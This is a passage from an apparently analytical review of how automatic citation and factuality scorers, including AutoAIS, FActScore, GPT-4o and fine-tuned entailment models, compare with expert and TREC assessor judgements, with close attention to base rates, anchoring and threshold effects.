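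| False claims rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Balanced accuracy | about 0.52 | about 0.51 |
| Accuracy of always answering "true" | 0.85 | 0.90 |

FActScore detects 10 of 150 false claims at the first base rate and 10 of 100 at the second. Its balanced accuracy is barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Labelling every claim "true" would have matched or beaten its overall score.

For all six systems, the overall score is between 0.795 and 0.886, while F1 on false claims is never higher than 0.158. The Google retrieve-and-read system has the second-best overall score, 0.865, which on its own would suggest that it is one of the easiest systems to check, but it has the worst F1 on false claims, 0.068.

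FActScore's lenient averaging is probably part of the problem, since it can pass a sentence that contains one wrong fact. Each fact was also checked against only three Google passages, although the experts had made the questions difficult to answer from one page.

### When the judge resembles the writer

In this study, FActScore's final judge was GPT-3.5, and the answers came from GPT-4 or from Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. OpenAI made both GPT models, and models trained on similar text may learn the same misconceptions. If GPT-4 writes a common error and the search results are vague, a judge that learned the same error may accept it. Clear evidence in the search results should reduce this risk, but technical questions often lack it.

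Later research supports part of this argument. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or a base architecture. The overlap is also larger among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement expected from high accuracy alone.

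A judge from another company may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten LLM judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and the correlation was about the same whether or not the judges came from the same provider. Suppose that a writer and a judge are each wrong about 20% of facts. If their errors were independent, the judge would be wrong about 20% of the writer's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.21, it would be wrong about 37% of them (0.2 + 0.21 × 0.8). The ten judges chose between pairs of answers, though, so the correlation may be different for a judge that checks facts against search results.

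ExpertQA cannot show whether resemblance was a cause, because it has no answers from an unrelated model to compare against. Malaviya and colleagues suggest something closer to the opposite, that ChatGPT may be better at judging claims GPT-4 wrote from its own knowledge, since false claims were hardest to detect in answers from the retrieve-and-read systems. The numbers fit this only loosely. F1 on false claims was 0.068 and 0.106 for the two retrieve-and-read systems and 0.132 and 0.158 for the two post-hoc ones, but 0.108 for GPT-4 alone. Differences this small could also come from the share of false claims in each group, because F1 on a rare class tends to fall as the class gets rarer.

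### How far the evidence goes

The AutoAIS result is the more reliable of the two. Experts had the evidence in front of them when they judged support, and the gap between 38 and 100 is too large to be explained by a few careless labels. The result does depend on the experts' standard. Under a stricter guideline that made no allowance for common sense, they would have agreed with some of the 62 rejections. Fine-tuning on some of the expert labels also raised recall sharply, so low recall is not a fixed property of entailment models.

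The factuality labels are less certain. Experts wrote some of their questions out of curiosity, so they may not have known the answers, and two or three minutes is not long to check a claim about reactor licensing or cancer treatment. Only one expert judged each claim, and Malaviya and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in the same field can disagree. Some of FActScore's apparent errors may be errors in the labels. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), experts rechecked a sample of disputed factuality labels without seeing either verdict, and they mostly agreed with a newer automatic checker.

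Both results are harder to interpret because each claim was a whole sentence. A label of "partial" support does not identify the faulty part unless the expert also wrote it down, and one doubtful word can make a long, otherwise correct sentence count as false. Smaller claims would have shown whether the scorer and the expert objected to the same detail. The pool of experts was also limited to English speakers, mostly from Europe, the Americas and Africa.

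The answering systems and FActScore date from 2023 and the AutoAIS model from 2022, and an entailment model with a 512-token limit is weak by current standards. But better scorers have not made the dataset easy. In 2026, Ding and colleagues compared the best results on four attribution datasets and found that its claims were still the hardest. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) found the same across eleven datasets of claims and source documents.

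## The case that language-model judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other

AutoAIS and FActScore agreed poorly with ExpertQA's experts. But researchers who favour LLM judges point out that people also disagree with each other about whether a source supports a claim, and miss things when they read quickly. They argue that if a scorer agrees with a person about as often as a second person would, it can replace the second person at a fraction of the cost. In their view, perfect agreement with one set of human labels is the wrong target because some of those labels are mistakes.

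The main evidence comes from *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, in which Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with human assessors on about 11,000 claims. They concluded that LLM judges "can be a reliable alternative for support assessment".

### GPT-4o and the TREC assessors

At the yearly Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), research groups run their systems on the same queries, and people trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assess the results. In the 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), systems searched a fixed collection of 113.5 million passages and wrote answers with citations for each sentence. Thakur and colleagues evaluated 45 submissions on 36 topics from Bing's search logs.

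A system could cite up to 20 passages for one sentence, but checking them all would have cost too much, so the assessors and GPT-4o judged only the first. It was usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, which makes the task easier than searching a whole web page. Both rated its support for the sentence as full, partial or none, and GPT-4o's prompt recommended the "according to" test from AIS. On 22 topics, the assessors judged 6,742 claims without seeing GPT-4o's labels. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label for each of 4,165 claims and could change it.

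When the assessors worked from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of claims. The table gives the percentage of claims with each pair of labels. Thakur and colleagues state five of the nine percentages in their text, and their label totals determine the other four.

| | Assessor: full | Assessor: partial | Assessor: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: full | 30.4 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 46.1 |
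| GPT-4o: partial | 8.9 | 11.9 | 15.1 | 35.9 |
| GPT-4o: none | 1.5 | 2.8 | 13.7 | 18.0 |
| Total | 40.8 | 24.5 | 34.7 | 100 |

With these totals, chance agreement is 34%, so kappa is only about 0.33. But few of the disagreements are extreme. One side chose "partial" in 83% of them, and the two sides split between "full" and "none" on only 7.4% of all claims. GPT-4o gave the more generous label in 70% of the disagreements, most often choosing "partial" where the assessor chose "none". Thakur and colleagues found that it sometimes did this when a passage shared the claim's theme but supported none of its content.

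Older scorers also have trouble with partial support. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) tested seven of them on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations labelled by Liu and colleagues' annotators. The best ones, including AutoAIS, separated full support from no support fairly well but struggled to tell partial support from either. Partial support covers both a sentence with one date missing from the source and a sentence that shares only one phrase with it, so careful readers can easily disagree about what belongs in the category.

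If only full support counts as a pass, GPT-4o and the assessors agree on 74% of claims, and kappa rises to about 0.47. GPT-4o then accepts about three-quarters of the claims that the assessors accepted and rejects about three-quarters of the rest. On ExpertQA, AutoAIS accepted 38% of the claims that the annotators accepted, though the claims, sources and guidelines were different.

### Seeing the model's label first

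Exact agreement was 72% on the topics where assessors started from GPT-4o's labels. Part of the increase is probably due to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen.

The label counts fit this explanation. Assessors agreed with GPT-4o on 33% of the claims it called partially supported when they couldn't see its labels, and on 59% when they could. Agreement rose much less for "full" (from 66% to 76%) and "none" (from 76% to 84%), where the evidence is usually clearer. Assessors still overruled plain mistakes when they could see the labels. GPT-4o called 6.3% of the claims fully supported where the assessor found no support, compared with 5.9% when the labels were hidden.

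Anchoring may not explain all of the 16-point increase, because the two conditions used different topics. GPT-4o chose "partial" less often on the second set, which may have made agreement easier. Seeing its labels may also have improved some human verdicts, for instance by leading an assessor to find a sentence they had missed. We can't tell from the 72% how often that happened, so the 56% is the better estimate of how often a person and GPT-4o agree independently.

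### Ranking the submissions

GPT-4o did much better at ranking systems. Thakur and colleagues gave each claim 1 point for full support, half a point for partial support and 0 for none. They averaged the points over a system's citations (weighted precision) and over all its sentences, including those without citations (weighted recall). For both measures and in both conditions, Kendall's tau between GPT-4o's ranking and the assessors' was above 0.79. A tau of 0.79 means the two rankings put about 89% of the possible pairs of the 45 systems in the same order.

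Rankings can agree this well because each system's score averages about 150 claims, even in the from-scratch condition alone, and most disagreements change a claim's score by only half a point. GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors, giving an average of 0.64 points per claim to their 0.53, but this raised nearly all the scores, and the same system came first on both lists, with 0.87 from GPT-4o and 0.79 from the assessors. The systems also varied greatly in quality, which made many pairs easy to order. GPT-4o and the assessors differed much more on the scores for a single system on a single topic.

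GPT-4o gave one submission a score of about 0.7, while the assessors gave it only about 0.1. GPT-4o and the assessors may not have been scoring the same text, because the assessors' results for that submission cover fewer than two sentences per answer and GPT-4o's cover 14.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result a year later, with a different model and longer queries. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B ranked the submissions much as NIST's assessors did, though agreement was less consistent on individual queries. Upadhyay and colleagues recommend the model as a substitute for people only when scoring whole submissions.

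### Re-judging the disputed claims

Thakur and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o or the assessor was right when the two disagreed. They drew about 15 disputed claims at random from each topic, 537 in all. A new person and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, which used GPT-4o's prompt, each judged these claims from scratch. The table shows Cohen's kappa, with the share of exact matches in brackets where they report it.

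| | From-scratch topics | Topics with visible labels |
|---|---|---|
| New person and GPT-4o | 0.29 (51%) | 0.27 (52%) |
| New person and first assessor | −0.03 (31%) | 0.07 (37%) |
| LLaMA and GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| LLaMA and first assessor | −0.20 | −0.06 |

The new person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first assessor, but both kappas are low, largely because Thakur and colleagues sampled only claims on which GPT-4o and the first assessor gave different labels. A third judge can match at most one of them on each claim. If the third judge matched each of them exactly half the time, and the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 33% and both kappas would be (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.25. The sample also excludes the easy claims, on which everyone would agree, so the kappa of −0.03 between the two people doesn't mean that people agree no better than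 chance on ordinary claims.

The exact matches are easier to interpret. On the from-scratch topics, GPT-4o matched the new person's labels on the sampled disputes 20 percentage points more often than the first assessor did, and disputed claims made up 44% of the total. On undisputed claims, GPT-4o and the first assessor gave the same label, so the new person would agree with both or neither. If the sample is typical of all the disputes, the new person would agree with GPT-4o on about nine more claims in every 100 than with the first assessor.

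That would mean GPT-4o agrees with this person more than a trained assessor does, but this is only one person, whose background Thakur and colleagues do not describe. This person labelled half of the disputed claims "full support", while the first assessors labelled 47% of them "no support" and both models labelled about half "partial support". The new person may have agreed with GPT-4o more often because they applied a more generous standard, not because GPT-4o's labels were more accurate. Thakur and colleagues also do not report how often two people agree on a random sample of claims, which is the most important figure for a claim about human agreement. LLaMA's agreement with GPT-4o adds little evidence, since language models tend to share errors.

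Still, some of the human labels were clearly wrong. One passage gave both Taylor Swift's and Joe Jonas's ages as 19, but an assessor marked the claim that both were 19 as unsupported. Other assessors missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, or accepted claims that the passage did not support, perhaps because they relied on memory. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as confusing police with security specialists and sometimes overlooking the end of a sentence.

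### Matching the task and the expertise

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, are more sceptical. They studied ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which AI systems answer computer-science questions with long, cited reports. Its LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each report on coverage of the expected points, relevance, citation precision and citation recall. Hwang and colleagues hired five annotators, four with PhDs, to compare reports.

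When two annotators chose the better of two reports, or declared a tie, they gave the same answer 55.0% of the time. The judge's overall scores agreed with the annotators' preferences almost as often, 51.6% of the time. But this comparison depends heavily on the systems involved. For two systems of similar quality, the annotators agreed with each other 55.3% of the time and with the judge 43.4% of the time. For two very different systems, they agreed with each other 73.1% of the time and with the judge 83.7% of the time. Giving half credit when only one annotator declared a tie would also raise agreement between annotators from 55.0% to 82.9%.

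A preference for one report also does not show whether its citations are sound. Hwang and colleagues therefore asked annotators to rate each quality separately, in two settings. "Near-experts" rated reports on existing questions in or close to their field. "Deep experts" wrote their own questions on topics they knew in depth, often from their research. The table shows how often the judge and the annotator agreed on which of two reports was better, or that the reports tied.

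| Quality | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |

With three possible answers, guessing would give about 33% agreement, so agreement was weak throughout. The rank correlations were lower for deep experts on all four qualities, and Hwang and colleagues concluded that the judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from 60 comparisons in one setting and 75 in the other, with different questions and one different system. The ten-point drop in citation recall could therefore easily be chance.

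When Hwang and colleagues showed annotators where the judge had disagreed with them about relevance, along with the judge's reasons where available, near-experts also switched to the judge's answer more often than deep experts, who more often called the difference subjective. If this holds for citations too, anchoring is a greater risk with people who know a topic only moderately well.

Agreement on citations was weak partly because the annotators and the LLM judge had checked different claims. Annotators picked five to eight claims central to a report, while the judge made its own selection. In a follow-up study, 15 researchers in AI and language processing judged the same 80 claims as the judge, using the same source excerpts. Agreement rose to 69% on whether a claim was fully supported (citation recall) and 75% on whether a citation supported its claim (citation precision).

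In 85% of the disagreements, or roughly 21 of the 80 claims, the judge accepted a claim as fully supported and the researcher did not. That is a lot for anyone who relies on the judge to catch bad citations. Some of the claims were unclear. Without those from Elicit, an AI research assistant whose claims often confused the researchers, the two figures were 75% and 81%. The sample is small, and the 69% has a margin of error of about ten points, but the result is close to the 74% from TREC when only full support counts as a pass. GPT-4o was too lenient there as well.

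### Newer validations

More recent studies report higher agreement. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba, on 200 statements. Its citation scores were identical to the human scores 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The annotators were the paper's own authors, who did not know which model had written each statement. They knew the scoring rules thoroughly and probably applied them more consistently than outsiders would have. Kappa for whether the cited text fully supported a statement was 0.71 when the sources were in chunks of one or two sentences, but 0.56 when the chunks had 16 or 32. Agreement on short passages may therefore not carry over to long ones.

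*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) supports this view most directly, because three people labelled all 200 citations in its sample, on a five-level scale from "fabricated" to "supported". The judge, GPT-4o mini, had an average kappa of 0.84 with the individual annotators and a kappa of 0.86 with their majority verdict. The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for more than two raters. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports much the same pattern for 70 clinical claims, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.86 among two annotators and an LLM judge.

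GPT-4o mini is the weaker model, so the quality of the judge cannot explain why these figures are so much higher than the 0.33 from TREC. The instructions are a more likely reason. Seo and colleagues gave the judge detailed rules for choosing between neighbouring labels, which makes agreement easier. They also told it to concentrate on the main claim, so that small unsupported additions would not count against a citation. This leniency, which AIS does not allow, removes many of the close cases.

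These studies are good evidence that an LLM judge can apply a written standard about as consistently as a trained person, at least when the standard is precise and the source is short. They are weaker evidence about agreement with experts. Seo and colleagues drew questions from 28 online communities, including ones for medicine and law, and recruited specialists to rate which kinds of source suit each field. But the three annotators, not the specialist panels, decided whether the citations were faithful.

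Like ExpertQA's experts, specialists might use background knowledge to accept some claims that trained assessors reject. They might also notice a misused term or a missing condition and reject claims that both the judge and the assessors accept. To find out which happens more often, researchers would need at least two specialists to judge the same claims in their own field. None of the general-domain studies here reports such a test of citation support.

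## The case for fine-tuning on expert labels, and what the gains consist of

The GPT-4o judge at TREC worked from a prompt, and the entailment model in AutoAIS was trained on general-purpose data; neither had learned from experts' verdicts. An obvious remedy is to fine-tune an existing scorer, which means training it further on claims that experts have labelled. The first results with ExpertQA's labels looked excellent.

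Fine-tuning can raise agreement with experts either by increasing a model's scores for good and bad claims alike, which has the same effect as lowering its threshold, or by improving its discrimination between them. The entailment model rejects the swimming-pool claim because the source does not mention calcium carbonate. If training makes the model more tolerant of examples missing from the source, it will accept the claim, as the expert did. But it will also accept a version that names table salt, which is also missing from the source and does not raise the pH of water. Its discrimination would improve only if it learned enough chemistry to accept calcium carbonate and still reject table salt.

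### From 0.53 to 0.86 on ExpertQA

Malaviya and colleagues fine-tuned the TRUE entailment model for three epochs on their training data. The table compares the model's predictions with the experts' judgements before and after fine-tuning.

| System that wrote the answer | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
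| Bing Chat | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Retrieve-and-read, Sphere | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Retrieve-and-read, Google | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Post-hoc, Sphere | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Post-hoc, Google | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| All | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

The tuned model accepts 91 of every 100 claims that the experts considered fully supported, up from 38, and its precision falls by only six points. F1 rises for all six systems.

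The tuned model is also more consistent across systems. Recall divided by precision gives the number of claims a scorer accepts for each claim that the experts fully support. Before tuning, this ratio was 0.86 for the Google retrieve-and-read system and 0.20 for the Google post-hoc system. After tuning, it is 1.13 and 1.23. This is a large improvement for developers who want to compare systems, and probably the best argument for fine-tuning on expert labels. The exception is GPT-4 used on its own, where the tuned model still misses about two-thirds of the supported claims.

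A scorer that accepted every claim would also have high recall, but it would give every system the same perfect score. To judge the tuned model, we therefore need to know how many unsupported claims it still rejects.

### What "domain split" means

Malaviya and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings improvements "across domains". They published instructions with their code for fine-tuning the TRUE model on the "domain split" of the data. Despite its name, this split includes every field in both training and testing, with 80% of each field's examples in the training set and 10% each in the validation and test sets. A model tested on medical claims has already seen many labelled medical claims in training, so the result gives no evidence about a field that is missing from the training data.

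The test set is also small. A tenth of ExpertQA is about 218 answers, or roughly 1,260 claims, and only about 17 of those answers come from GPT-4 alone. The published scores are broken down by answering system but not by field. A breakdown by field would mean little, because each field has only about seven answers.

The same experts may appear on both sides of the split, because its description mentions no rule for keeping each expert's questions together. The model may have learned the habits of the people whose verdicts it was later tested on. That would help an organisation that wants to extend its own reviewers' judgements to more claims, but the scores would be a poor guide to how well the model predicts the judgements of new reviewers.

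### How many bad claims does the tuned model catch?

Precision and recall are not enough to answer this without the base rate. If p is the base rate, R the recall and P the precision, the share of unsupported claims that the scorer wrongly accepts is

pR(1 − P) / [P(1 − p)]

Malaviya and colleagues do not give the base rate of their test set, so the next table applies the formula to their overall scores at three plausible base rates, assuming that the "before" and "after" figures cover the same mix of claims.

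| Base rate | Unsupported claims caught, before | Unsupported claims caught, after | Balanced accuracy, before | Balanced accuracy, after | F1 of always "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 88% | 53% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 84% | 40% | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 79% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

In every row, the tuned model catches far fewer unsupported claims than the original did, but whether it is better overall depends on the base rate. At a base rate of 70%, balanced accuracy rises by nine points, which would be a success. At 80%, it falls by three points, and the tuned model has a lower F1 than a scorer that accepts every claim. The two models have equal balanced accuracy at a base rate of about 78%.

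Other researchers' versions of the dataset give some idea of the true figure. *MiniCheck* includes 7,475 ExpertQA claims, and experts marked 78% of those in the development half and 80% of those in the test half as supported. Hobbs and Hinson count 2,971 supported and 731 unsupported claims in the test half. These proportions would put the tuned model at or slightly below break-even.

But these numbers depend on which claims the researchers kept. The *MiniCheck* version has about 1,560 unsupported claims, while Li and colleagues used about 2,760, if none are repeats. Li's team may have counted claims that came with little or no evidence, which *MiniCheck* left out. In medicine and law, only about two-thirds of the claims had full support. A base rate anywhere from 70% to 80% is plausible, so the published scores could reflect a substantial gain in discrimination or none at all.

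### A test with equal numbers of each label

AttributionBench gives a clearer answer, because Li and colleagues balanced the labels and reported both kinds of error. The table lists its seven datasets.

| Dataset | What people judged | Training claims | Test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' own questions | 4,442 | 612 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | Answers from four AI search engines (Liu and colleagues' annotations) | 4,784 | 600 |
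| AttributedQA | Short answers to Google users' questions, with Wikipedia as evidence | 2,000 | 230 |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions from ELI5, a forum for simple explanations | 2,096 | 168 |
| BEGIN | Replies from dialogue systems | none | 436 |
| HAGRID | GPT-3.5 answers, with Wikipedia as evidence | none | 1,088 |
| AttrEval-GenSearch | New Bing answers (Yue and colleagues' annotations) | none | 162 |

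The training set has 13,322 claims. The third that come from ExpertQA are the only ones with expert labels, so the experiment tests fine-tuning on human labels in general rather than on expert labels alone. Li and colleagues kept the last three datasets out of training to see whether fine-tuning would help on unfamiliar material.

Li and colleagues compared eight models before and after fine-tuning, from a 770-million-parameter version of Google's FLAN-T5 to GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning raised macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, by an average of 9.0 points on the four datasets in the training mix and 4.6 points on the three others. No tuned model averaged more than 78.5 on the first four, which they considered far from good enough for practical use.

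The average improvement of 9.0 points includes some easy gains. Before tuning, the smallest FLAN-T5 rejected almost every supported claim in LFQA and scored 37.2, close to the 33.3 that a scorer would get by rejecting everything. Tuning raised its score to 83.3. This is one of 32 combinations of model and dataset, but it contributes about 1.4 of the 9.0 points.

The average gain of 4.6 points does not match the preprint's table for the three held-back datasets. In that table, the two smallest FLAN-T5 models have identical results before and after tuning, to the last decimal place. Both models' results changed noticeably on the other four datasets, so somebody almost certainly copied the wrong rows. The average gain calculated from the table is 4.0 points for all eight models, or 5.3 for the six whose results changed. The printed average, which Li and colleagues repeat on their project page,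 lies between the two, so a typical gain of four or five points is probably right.

The mistake matters more for another of their findings, that the smallest tuned FLAN-T5 outperforms GPT-3.5 on unfamiliar datasets even when GPT-3.5 reasons step by step. FLAN-T5 scored 78.8 and GPT-3.5 scored 77.9, but the FLAN-T5 score comes from one of the doubtful rows.

### The same model on the same dataset

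One of the eight models was the TRUE model that Malaviya and colleagues had tuned. Its macro-F1 on AttributionBench's ExpertQA claims rose from 54.5 to 57.1, a much smaller gain than the rise from 0.53 to 0.86.

Balanced accuracy rose from 54.9% to 58.6% because one kind of error fell by more than the other rose. Li and colleagues report both kinds as percentages of all test claims. Supported claims that the model rejected fell from 27.3% to 11.3%, while unsupported claims that it accepted rose from 17.8% to 30.1%. Half of the claims are supported, so doubling each figure gives the error rate within its class. The model therefore accepted 77% of supported claims, up from 45%, and rejected 40% of unsupported claims, down from 64%.

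The tuned model was much more lenient but only slightly better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. It accepted about 98 more supported claims and about 75 more unsupported ones, a net gain of 23 correct verdicts out of 612. That gain could be due to chance. If 173 verdicts changed and each change was equally likely to help or hurt, a net difference this large would occur about 8% of the time.

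One can calculate what F1 this model would get on data with more supported claims if its accuracy on each class stayed the same, but neither research group reports this.

| Base rate | F1 before tuning | F1 after tuning | F1 of always "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

At a base rate of 75%, a gain of less than four points in balanced accuracy becomes a 20-point gain in F1. Malaviya and colleagues' 33-point gain is larger, but the pattern is the same. In every row, the tuned model still does worse than a scorer that accepts everything.

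Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the proportion of supported claims in the training data. Li and colleagues trained on equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, while Malaviya and colleagues describe no such balancing. If 80% of the training claims are supported, the odds of support are 4 to 1 before considering the evidence. A well-calibrated model adjusts those odds according to the evidence. If the evidence is three times as typical of unsupported claims as of supported ones, the odds become 4 × 1/3, or 1.33 to 1, and the model still classifies the claim as supported at a threshold of 0.5. After balanced training, the odds would be 1 to 3, and the model would classify the same claim as unsupported. A model can therefore become lenient just by learning how common supported claims are, which would fit the higher recall in Malaviya and colleagues' experiment (91%, against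 77% in AttributionBench).

The two experiments also differ in their training data, inputs and training settings. Malaviya and colleagues trained only on ExpertQA, so their model may have learned more about experts' standards than one that also had to fit three other datasets. Their model saw only two sentences of a long source, whereas Li and colleagues gave theirs up to 2,048 tokens of evidence. The first experiment could still have produced a better result, but only Li and colleagues report enough to measure discrimination directly.

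### Other models reach the same ceiling

The TRUE model's error rate was not unusually high. The next table gives the error rates that Li and colleagues report for several models on the same 612 ExpertQA claims.

| Model | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 (770 million), untuned | 5% | 97% | 51.3% |
| FLAN-T5 (770 million), tuned | 80% | 35% | 57.3% |
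| AttrScore-Alpaca (7 billion), untuned | 25% | 78% | 51.2% |
| AttrScore-Alpaca (7 billion), tuned | 56% | 67% | 61.5% |
| FLAN-UL2 (20 billion), untuned | 64% | 55% | 59.5% |
| FLAN-UL2 (20 billion), tuned | 74% | 50% | 62.1% |
| GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning, untuned | 68% | 54% | 60.8% |

AttrScore-Alpaca, which Yue and colleagues had already trained on related tasks, made the largest gain in balanced accuracy, about ten points, but it started at little better than guessing. The models that started higher gained less, and all eight tuned models ended between 57% and 62%. The best, FLAN-UL2, was barely ahead of an untuned GPT-3.5 with a good prompt. With 612 claims, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so that lead is very weak evidence that FLAN-UL2 is better.

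Macro-F1 can exaggerate a gain even when the labels are balanced. The smallest FLAN-T5 went from rejecting nearly everything to accepting most claims, and its macro-F1 rose by 16.8 points, from 38.2 to 55.0, while its balanced accuracy rose by only 6.0. On a balanced test, a scorer that always gives the same verdict has a macro-F1 of 33.3, and one that guesses at random has about 50. A model can therefore gain up to 17 points by becoming less one-sided, without learning anything about which claims are supported.

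Tuning improved macro-F1 on ExpertQA by an average of 6.4 points across all eight models, and balanced accuracy by about four points. The rest of the macro-F1 gain came from a better balance between the two kinds of error.

### Where fine-tuning clearly works

In the same training run, fine-tuning improved the TRUE model much more on Stanford-GenSearch. The table shows the model's results on all four datasets it was trained on.

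| Dataset | Supported claims accepted, before → after | Unsupported claims rejected, before → after | Balanced accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 45% → 77% | 64% → 40% | 54.9% → 58.6% |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 69% → 83% | 68% → 81% | 68.5% → 81.8% |
| AttributedQA | 86% → 92% | 84% → 75% | 85.2% → 83.5% |
| LFQA | 64% → 82% | 98% → 90% | 80.9% → 86.3% |

On Stanford-GenSearch, fine-tuning made the model better at both accepting supported claims and rejecting unsupported ones. Changing the threshold alone cannot do both, because a lower threshold can only add acceptances and a higher one can only add rejections. The model must therefore have learned to rank supported claims above unsupported ones more reliably. On LFQA, the model became moderately more lenient and also better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. On AttributedQA, it became more lenient and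 slightly less accurate.

The Stanford-GenSearch results also show that a small model tuned on human labels can outperform an untuned GPT-4. AttrScore-Alpaca reached a macro-F1 of 82.8 after tuning, while GPT-4 scored 71.7 with step-by-step reasoning. On ExpertQA, the scores were 61.3 and 59.2.

The amount of training data does not explain the contrast. Stanford-GenSearch supplied 4,784 training claims and ExpertQA 4,442, and the average evidence length was also similar, at 465 and 515 words.

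The labels themselves are a more likely explanation. Liu and colleagues' annotators all followed one set of guidelines, and a model can learn that shared standard from examples. ExpertQA's experts each decided what counted as common sense in their own work. A few thousand examples may be enough to teach a model that experts are often forgiving, but not when a chemist or a lawyer would be.

If that is right, expert labels are harder to learn from than crowd workers' labels because they contain knowledge missing from the source, which is also what makes them valuable. This explanation is still a guess, because the two datasets also differ in their questions and in the systems that wrote the answers.

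### The missing control

One could separate the two effects by finding the threshold at which the untuned model's scores agree best with the experts on the training claims, then applying it to the test claims. Any further gain from fine-tuning is better discrimination. Neither Malaviya and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report this comparison or the AUROC before and after tuning, which would serve the same purpose.

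If the goal is a high F1, one version of this control needs no experiment. Setting the threshold to zero makes the scorer accept every claim, which gives an F1 above 0.86 whenever more than about 75% of claims are supported. About 80% are supported in the *MiniCheck* version of ExpertQA, so a zero threshold would beat the tuned model's published F1 there. Lipton and colleagues' proof implies that a weak scorer tuned for F1 will be lenient in this way.

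*MiniCheck* comes closest to providing the missing control for balanced accuracy. It tests the TRUE model on the half of ExpertQA that it uses, first with the usual threshold of 0.5 and then with a threshold chosen on the labels in the other half. The model is otherwise unchanged.

| | ExpertQA | Liu and colleagues' search-engine claims |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold only (*MiniCheck*) | 55.6% → 56.8% | 59.5% → 61.5% |
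| Full fine-tuning (AttributionBench) | 54.9% → 58.6% | 68.5% → 81.8% |

On ExpertQA, changing the threshold alone raised balanced accuracy by 1.2 points, and full fine-tuning raised it by 3.7. The 2.5-point difference suggests that fine-tuning also improved discrimination a little, although it is within the margin of error. On the search-engine claims, the difference is 11 points, which is much too large to dismiss.

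The rows are not strictly comparable. They use different samples, and for the search-engine claims *MiniCheck* supplied whole web pages, averaging about 1,800 words, whereas AttributionBench supplied extracts. The longer sources probably explain the lower starting point of 59.5%.

A new threshold helps some scorers far more than the TRUE model. In *MiniCheck*, adjusting the threshold of SummaC-CV, an older scorer that combines entailment scores from different parts of a document, raised its score on ExpertQA by 4.4 points, more than the TRUE model gained there from full fine-tuning. Over all ten datasets in the benchmark, SummaC-CV gained an average of 9.2 points. Researchers who saw a gain that large after fine-tuning might have concluded that the model had learned a great deal from the labels, even though a new threshold alone can produce it.

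The TRUE model probably gained less because of how its scores are distributed. Most scorers of this type give scores very close to 0 or 1, according to *MiniCheck*, so small changes to the threshold affect few claims. Fine-tuning may be the more practical way to make such a scorer stricter or more lenient, but it needs more labels. A team can fit a threshold, which is a single number, with far fewer labels than the 4,442 ExpertQA claims in AttributionBench's training set.

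Changing an LLM judge's prompt can have much the same effect as moving a threshold. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 accepted too many claims with their basic prompt, so they wrote stricter versions. In one, they told the model to break the claim and the source into parts, and in another, to check that the source explicitly supported every part. In a third, they also allowed reasonable inference, much as an expert would. Overall accuracy improved only slightly, and the main effect was to replace one kind of error with the other.

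They also tried giving GPT-3.5 the question and the full answer, which ExpertQA's experts could see. Although some claims make sense only in context, this did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse. When given the question, the model tended to reject well-supported claims that did not answer it precisely. Giving a scorer more text is evidently not enough for it to use the extra information that experts have.

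### How much discrimination is left to gain

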